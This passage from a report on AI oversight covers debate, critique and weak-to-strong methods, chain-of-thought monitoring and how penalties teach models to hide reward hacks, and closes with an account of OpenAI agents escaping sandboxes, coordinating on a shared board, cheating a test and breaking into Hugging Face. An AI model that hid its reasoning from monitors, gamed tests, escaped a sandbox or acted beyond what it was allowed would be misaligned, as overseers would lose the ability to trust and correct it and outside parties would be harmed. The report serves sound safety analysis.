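Debate worked best in early experiments when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, so part of the benefit may have come from quoting evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model wrote an answer and another criticised it. In three of five pairings, this worked better than letting the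 first copy defend its answer unopposed, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

Debate can also help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two statements about obscure technologies. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is still a weak result, since guessing would score 50%, but reading an AI's argument for only one statement didn't help. Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. In one setting, it raised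 GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Developers could also use debate in training, where a model has many chances to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two.

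This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. But the limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle fault.

### AI-assisted critique

A simpler approach is to have an AI point out possible faults and let a person decide. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

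More review comments don't always lead to better decisions. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert developers find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved them no time. The reviews had redirected the developers' attention. In the same way, twenty correct remarks about untidy code could keep the manager from noticing the line that diverts her money.

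### Weak-to-strong training

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a model at the level of GPT-4 on answers from a far less capable model, at the level of GPT-2. The stronger model did much better than the weaker one, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts. This is probably because the stronger model already had the ability and needed the answers only to learn which task to perform.

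Researchers measure success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60, and the student scores 80 when trained on correct answers but 75 when trained on the teacher's answers, the student has recovered 75% of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to use AI to improve these methods. Two researchers spent seven days on four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, they found no statistically significant improvement.

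The agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but their problem had a clear numerical score, which they could calculate only because they had the correct answers. Nobody will have correct answers for tasks that no person can do or check.

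Weak-to-strong methods can also fail on unfamiliar data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), the best method matched a model trained on correct labels on familiar data, but fell about 5 points short on new kinds of data. Training on correct labels from the familiar data left about the same gap, so most of the loss came from the change of task rather than the weak teacher.

### Four oversight games

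In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games to find out how oversight changes as models improve. In each game, some models acted as overseers and others tried to defeat them. The researchers used the results to give each model a separate Elo rating for each role.

Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in rating into a chance of winning. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

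p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps, as when a model already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly.

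They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points above the original overseer's, allowing for intermediate overseers where these would help.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
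| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games at least partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others.

The trends are more encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better overseers but were no better as opponents. Both roles improved in Mafia, with overseers improving faster. In Backdoor Code, the game closest to the manager's problem, opponents improved faster. More capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it, and people could often spot these backdoors easily. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trends may be different for the much more capable models of late 2026.

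### A chain of overseers

If a system is too strong for its overseer, a developer could try using a series of intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, because a single failure puts an untrustworthy model in charge of the next step.

Suppose the final system's general rating is 1,200 points above the first overseer's. Suppose also that the task favours overseers by 600 points, so that when two models have the same general rating, the one acting as overseer has a task rating 600 points higher. Finally, suppose each extra point of general rating adds one point to a model's task rating in either role. With n equal steps, the opponent's general lead at each step is 1,200/n, and the overseer's advantage reduces this by 600. The chance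 that the whole chain succeeds is therefore

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((1200/n − 600)/400))]ⁿ.

| Steps | Opponent's general lead per step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 600 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 400 | 76% | 44% |
| 6 | 200 | 91% | 56% |
| 10 | 120 | 94% | 54% |
| 20 | 60 | 96% | 42% |

Adding steps helps at first because each overseer faces a weaker opponent. But each step also adds a chance to fail, since even against an opponent of equal general ability, an overseer with a 600-point advantage fails about 3% of the time. The chance of success peaks at just under 57% with seven steps. Beyond that, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of facing weaker opponents.

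The chain also works only if the task favours the overseer. Without the 600-point advantage, one step succeeds 0.1% of the time and a three-step chain about 0.08%. The opponent is ahead at every step, so adding steps only gives it more chances to win. A developer would do better to look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer, as a short critique may, than to add more models to the chain.

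Even 57% is far below the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite a US target of less than one case of nuclear core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. A developer would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If it had a 10% chance of permanently losing control each time, its chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven generations.

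### When the assumptions fail

Multiplying the chances together is correct only if the steps fail independently. If all six steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 91% of the time instead of 56%. But a model with a slight fault might pass its check and then be a slightly worse overseer, which would make every later step less reliable than the formula implies. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could help or hurt. They tested only single steps, not a whole chain.

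Shared weaknesses are a more obvious problem when a developer uses several overseers at the same step. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but two copies of one model might miss the same 10%. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites evidence that AI judges prefer their own answers, which is harmful when those answers are wrong. Carro and colleagues found that adding AI judges didn't significantly improve a group's accuracy, although a weighted vote raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. When similar AI judges discussed a question, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than an incorrect one.

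The formula also depends on a measure of capability, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. To apply the formula to a system more capable than any that exists, a developer would have to extend the fitted line past the data, and overseers' skill might level off before that point. A model that underperformed on purpose would look easier to oversee than it was. In the games, the opponents schemed because the researchers had told them to, and models that learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

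Most importantly, the overseers must be trustworthy. A high rating shows that a model can find faults, but not that it will report them. An overseer with its own reasons to pass a system could approve it despite its faults, and Engels and colleagues note that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive their judge. The first overseer's trustworthiness also has to come from outside the chain.

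### AI that already supervises AI

OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every proposed code change inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in a post that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of the comments on code written by people.

The coding agent and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, though they have no direct way to measure this. So far, they have found the reviewer about as effective on AI-written code as on human code. They chose to let it miss some real faults to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. They warn that a team might treat a clean review as a guarantee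 of safety, when review is only one safeguard alongside others such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

A coding agent normally has to ask a person before it acts outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature OpenAI released in April 2026 that lets a separate AI agent approve or refuse these actions instead. With this feature, the coding agent stops for human approval about 200 times less often, and the reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it gets.

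This would certainly help a clerk who can check only 40 of 400 payments an hour. But the approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewer catches dangerous requests. If 99% of requests are harmless, a reviewer that approved everything would have almost the same approval rate as a good one. The best way for the firm to find out how the reviewer handles the other 1% is to plant some dangerous requests.

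### Checking can be easier than producing

One reason for hope is that an overseer may not need to be as capable as the system it checks. People can check a completed sudoku that they couldn't have solved. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about code, where writing a correct change may take a broad search but one well-chosen test may be enough to show that a change is wrong. Their reviewer found a large share of the serious problems in a test set with only a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. However, the set contained only problems that people had already identified.

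The best example comes from mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that a smooth force can make an idealised fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Cook estimated in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper by hand.

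Lean is far less capable than the agents that found the proof. It relies on a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it independently. A long or flattering argument might persuade a human judge or a language model, but it wouldn't affect the kernel's result. The proof doesn't have to be readable either. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

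Mathematicians have begun to rely on this kind of check. Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Buckmaster held back one result because its verification in Lean wasn't finished.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of proving that every prime number above 2 is odd. A careless or dishonest translator could instead write a theorem about a prime number that equals 4. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless because no such number exists. Even so, checking a theorem's statement is usually much less work for the reviewer than checking a 166-page proof.

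### Goals without a checker

De Moura originally developed Lean to prove that computer code was correct, so the manager could use it for part of her problem. She could ask for a proof that the new program never pays more than $1,000 without approval and never sends money to an account outside an approved list. She would then have to read those two requirements instead of 30,000 lines of code.

But she also wants the program to pay only genuine invoices, and whether an invoice is genuine depends on what happened outside the computer. She wants the agent to answer complaints fairly, but nobody has a formal definition of a fair email. This is the problem of validity from the 2015 agenda.

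*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, argues that every automatic check is a stand-in for what people want. People often can't state all their requirements until they see a result that breaks one. Training makes the problem worse through reward hacking, in which a model learns to pass the check without doing what people want.

The Qwen Team found that its models sometimes cheated even on programming tasks, where tests can run automatically, by looking up the original fix or altering the tests. Monitoring their behaviour and removing badly designed tasks cut the share of tasks they solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%. The team doesn't expect any fixed check to last, since a more capable model may find new ways around it.

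The available checks all have drawbacks. Automatic tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what people want. AI judges can assess more of it, also with few resources, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are harder to exploit, but there aren't enough of them to review everything.

An agent's work also differs from a proof in when it can be checked. A false proof does no harm before Lean checks it, but an agent often has to act before anyone can tell whether its decision was right. The manager may learn that a supplier was a fraud only weeks after the agent has paid.

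## Reading a model's written reasoning

The manager might not have to wait weeks to discover a fraudulent supplier if she could see why the agent decided to pay it. Many AI models write intermediate text before they answer or act. This written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, can include information missing from the result. The payment record might show only that $900 went to a new account, while the reasoning might also show that the address didn't match the order and that the agent skipped checking it to meet the deadline. A person or a second AI model that read this in time could stop the payment.

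### Why the text is informative

Models write out their reasoning because it helps them do longer calculations. A standard model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can do in a row. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue. Long plans therefore tend to pass through text that people can read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this an opportunity for safety, but warned that monitoring the reasoning misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

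"Monitorability" is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the model's instructions, such as by adding a hint, and checks whether the reasoning reveals the effect. A process test checks whether a monitor can tell how the model reached its answer. An outcome-property test checks whether a monitor can tell if the result has some feature, such as a hidden shortcut. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

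### When the text and the decision come apart

A model's written reasoning is part of its output, not a log of its calculations. The model has learned to write it because doing so tends to lead to answers that score well. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and it often doesn't.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer the next question with (A), but they justified that answer on its merits in their explanations and didn't mention the pattern. Anthropic cites this work among its reasons for treating reasoning transcripts cautiously when it investigates whether a model recognised that an action was harmful.

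Unfaithful reasoning can still help an overseer. If the agent writes that it is skipping a check, the manager has a good reason to look at the payment. If it writes nothing suspicious, she learns much less, because the agent may have skipped the check without saying so. How much less depends on how often the agent does this, and training can change that rate.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

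In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks (shortcuts) to a model's written reasoning, and found out how much that reasoning can change as a result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model, so the error didn't affect Gemini 4 Argon.

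*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

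Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in those features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of silent shortcuts roughly quadruples. Shortcuts that the model mentions at all fall by only about 10%, while hacking-related terms fall by 61%, so the model may have been describing these shortcuts more briefly or in blander words.

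Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts, since models often discover more of them as training goes on. At the end of training, the penalized model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so the monitor was less reliable but still of some use.

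### Why the sign disappears and the conduct stays

Suppose, for example, that a shortcut earns a model 10 points, while an honest solution earns 6 on average because it sometimes fails. The developer subtracts 5 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Score for the solution | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 10 | −5 | 5 |
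| Takes a shortcut silently | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training strengthens whatever scores best, which here is the silent shortcut. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because some of its attempts will leave out the incriminating sentence by chance, and those attempts score higher. Raising the penalty to 20 wouldn't help, because the silent shortcut would still score 10.

The penalty works better if it depends on the solution. If the developer could recognise every shortcut from the code, both kinds of shortcut would earn 5 and an honest solution would score higher. If the developer recognises a shortcut with probability q, its expected score is 10 − 5q, so an honest solution scores higher only if q is above 80%. Raising the penalty to 20 lowers that threshold to 20%. But developers who could reliably recognise shortcuts from the code would have less need to read the reasoning.

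Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already produced this effect deliberately in 2025. They trained a model on programming tasks while another model read its reasoning, and they lowered the reward when the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The researchers advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to written reasoning, even though that means tolerating some unpleasant text. Google's run adds evidence that this can also happen by accident.

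Such accidents are not rare. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that OpenAI accidentally let the AI graders that set rewards see the reasoning of several recent models during training. Anthropic made a similar mistake with models including Claude Mythos and Opus 4.6. OpenAI's analysis found no clear damage to monitorability, and the reviewer, who works for an outside safety organisation, mostly agreed. The harm probably depends on what the grader rewards. A grader that sees the reasoning but scores something else gives the model less incentive to hide a shortcut than a grader that penalises every mention of the shortcut.

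Reasoning can also become misleading without being graded. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models that learned to cheat during training. Some runs included a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. In those runs, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. This is probably because the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged the trained model from writing about it.

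### Reasoning without writing

Developers can, at least in principle, avoid grading a model's written reasoning, but it is harder to avoid making models that don't need to write it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined how pretraining, model design, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models affect two proxy measures of monitorability.

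Two abilities could make a model's written reasoning less useful to an overseer. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning beforehand. A model that can work out a plan this way leaves less to read. The second is controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, for example by writing it in a different language. A model that can do this might also be able to keep a plan out of the text.

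Wang and colleagues found that the ability to reason without writing improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, or piece of a word, in ordinary text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. If that probability rises to 1/4, perplexity falls to 4. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, is largely meant to lower perplexity.

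One plausible reason for the connection is that some of that text contains answers without any working, such as "17 × 24 = 408". To predict 408, the model has to do the multiplication inside its layers, because the text has no room for the steps. Better prediction therefore tends to require more silent calculation. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to work without written reasoning, and called on all the leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models.

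Some design changes have a similar effect. A "looped" model sends its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can take more steps without producing any text. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly such a model. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported safety researchers' concern that the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the November study, had warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

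The findings on controllability are less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported as good news that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and text from other models can increase controllability. *The First Few Tokens Matter (2026)* notes that researchers still don't know whether more controllable models are harder to monitor, though one earlier study found that controllability predicts which models will obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring.

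Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still do so, especially if this improves the answer. Even so, they conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

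In an interview with Wiblin, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind predicted that monitoring of written reasoning will last longer than most people think, while many others worry that it could break down within a year or two. Reasoning in writing makes models more capable, so developers have a commercial reason to keep it. But this incentive preserves only the written reasoning that the hardest tasks require. An agent that needs to write pages to prove a theorem may still be able to decide to skip a check on an invoice without writing anything.

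### Training for readable reasoning

Developers might be able to restore some of the information that training removes from a model's reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable (2026)* proposes training models to make their reasoning as informative as possible about what they then do. The method recovered much of the lost monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative in several ways, including through direct pressure from a monitor. It also helped monitors predict the safety-related behaviour of undamaged models across three benchmarks.

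Unlike Google's accidental penalty, which rewarded the model for leaving information out, the new method rewards it for including information. Still, it gives developers a reason to train on text that Google and OpenAI try to leave alone, so a badly designed reward could do harm. The researchers say that such training should avoid making a model better at choosing when its reasoning is legible. The results are encouraging for models that have merely become terse. They are weaker evidence about a model that has learned to hide something specific, because such a model could describe most of its behaviour accurately and omit the part that matters.

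### Reading internal activity

Besides reading a model's text, overseers could examine the numbers that pass between its layers while it works. Research on what these numbers mean is called interpretability. One of its simpler tools is a probe, a small program that learns from examples to recognise a pattern of internal activity associated with something such as lying. A probe could warn the manager about a payment even if the agent wrote nothing suspicious. The training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* also improved predictions from probes, so reading the text and using probes may complement each other.

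Interpretability researchers once hoped to explain completely how a model works, which would give engineers much more than warnings. Engineers could then check directly for a dangerous goal, much as they can inspect the design of a bridge. Nobody has yet explained a frontier model this completely.

A more modest approach is to train a second model to translate internal activity into ordinary text for an overseer to read. But a translation is hard to check because nobody has a correct one to compare it with. Researchers can train a model to hold a secret and see whether the translator reports it, but success shows only that the translator can find secrets like the planted one. A fluent translation might still be wrong, so faithfulness is a problem for translations as well as for written reasoning. If developers trained a model against a monitor of its internal activity, the model might learn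 to behave the same way using a different internal pattern. These tools are therefore most useful as an additional check, particularly when the written reasoning shows nothing suspicious but the action seems odd.

### What a duty to monitor is worth

A regulator or a customer can easily require someone to read an agent's reasoning, but Google's figures suggest that the value of this requirement can vary a lot. Suppose a model produces 10,000 solutions, 1,000 of which contain shortcuts, and an overseer rejects every solution whose reasoning mentions one. At the start of training, the reasoning doesn't mention 11.2% of the shortcuts, so 112 get through among 9,112 accepted solutions, or about one in 81. By the end of training, shortcuts are 26% more common and the reasoning doesn't mention 36.4% of them, so 459 get through among 9,199, or about one in 20.

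The overseer does the same job in both cases, and an inspector who checked only whether someone read the reasoning would find full compliance. The difference arose during training, which the firm using the agent can't see.

A useful rule therefore has to apply to developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies develop and publish standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is. In the EU, the results could go to the AI Office, since Constantin notes that developers report on monitorability to that office under the EU's code of practice. Developers should also disclose whether any reward in training depended on the reasoning, even by accident, because such training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, and a test can miss the omission.

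They would need to repeat these tests for each new version, and sometimes for old ones. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. Firms that relied on reading its reasoning could not have known that this safeguard might be weaker than it looked.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends using written reasoning as one of several layers of protection. The payment cap at the bank is another layer for the manager.

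## Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for some of its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. During those tests and the training runs before them, AI agents escaped their sandboxes. Hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

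Permits, spending caps and most of the EU's duties start to apply when a developer releases a system or puts it into use. Here the harm came earlier, mostly from a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release.

### From a stray note to a break-in

OpenAI runs many training and testing tasks in sandboxes. Most of the agents in them were meant to work alone, and many without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run used that service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that came across such notes began to answer them, and the service became a message board. By the end of the month, agents had also found a way to reach the internet and shared the method on the board.

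Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together when OpenAI's staff received warnings and what they did about them. Combined with OpenAI's own timeline, their dates give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note during a training run |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the notes and the internet access but stops nothing |
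| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service; a monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests; agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is behind it |
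| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it begins stopping the tests, traces the break-in to its own models and says so publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models |

The July tests included ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran the test without the filters that stop its products from helping with serious hacking. The prototype, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was responsible for most of what followed, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents that were stuck on a task searched online for solutions and identified Hugging Face as a possible source. They got in using previously unknown software flaws and login details that people had accidentally exposed.

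The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, made this incident the subject of its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps. People had, however, chosen the task, reduced the safeguards and restarted the tests after the July crash.

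METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported their findings that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face, whereas people had previously assumed that one or two had. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They spent the following days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

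At Hugging Face, agents ran their own commands on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read data from the other two. From 13 to 19 July, agents returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products.

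In September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) described how OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as another message board. In May, some of the agents had edited the wiki under a name that looked identical to its administrator's. OpenAI had apparently known about this for months.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged a suspicious combination of signals, and the company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face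 systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs 54 days before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI attributes the delay partly to poor communication, since the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the crash as a security problem, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. This wiped the board but didn't address the agents' tendency to create one, and they had a new board within about a day.

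On 28 July, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred researchers from using it. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, the company found a last checkpoint, a saved version of a model, still running on 29 July.

The control loop failed mainly at the decision between sensing and intervention. Sensing worked at least partly, because people and monitoring tools picked up signs in May, June and early July, but nobody with the authority to stop the runs put those signs together in time. Intervention worked once someone ordered it. Yue, by contrast, knew at once what was wrong but couldn't reach the switch.

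### What training had to do with it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel identifies reward hacking as one way this happens.

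Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's own investigation. In a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly looked for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Some of these attempts led to higher scores, so training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in its cybersecurity tests.

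The test made the incident worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

A simple scoring rule shows why an agent might cheat rather than give up. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing. On an impossible task, an honest agent can only score 0, so cheating with even a 1% chance of success scores better on average. OpenAI now wants to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. If stopping earns 0.2 points, cheating scores better on average only if it works more than 20% of the time. But the same rule would teach agents to abandon honest attempts with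 less than a 20% chance of success, which is a serious drawback in a test of very hard problems. Graders could reserve the reward for impossible tasks, but they would need to know which tasks are impossible.

The attack didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the hidden answer, but they had read in the published description of ExploitGym that an answer counts only if the agent found it through the intended flaw. They kept attacking Hugging Face to meet that condition, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check. This resembles the coin experiment described earlier, because in both cases training shaped behaviour that continued when it was no longer rewarded.

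OpenAI also trains some agents to divide a task among themselves and talk to one another. It believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone, which then influenced each other. One agent stopped because its instructions covered a test target and not a real company. Another agent posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on. Other agents who read the board declined to take part, and a few tried to block the transfer of private data.

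This explanation is plausible but only partly tested. METR's review left out the earlier incidents in training, so the evidence on how the habits developed comes from OpenAI alone. That evidence shows that probing and unauthorised messages became more common as training went on. OpenAI hasn't shown that training the model differently would have prevented the July break-in.

### The objection to "rogue"

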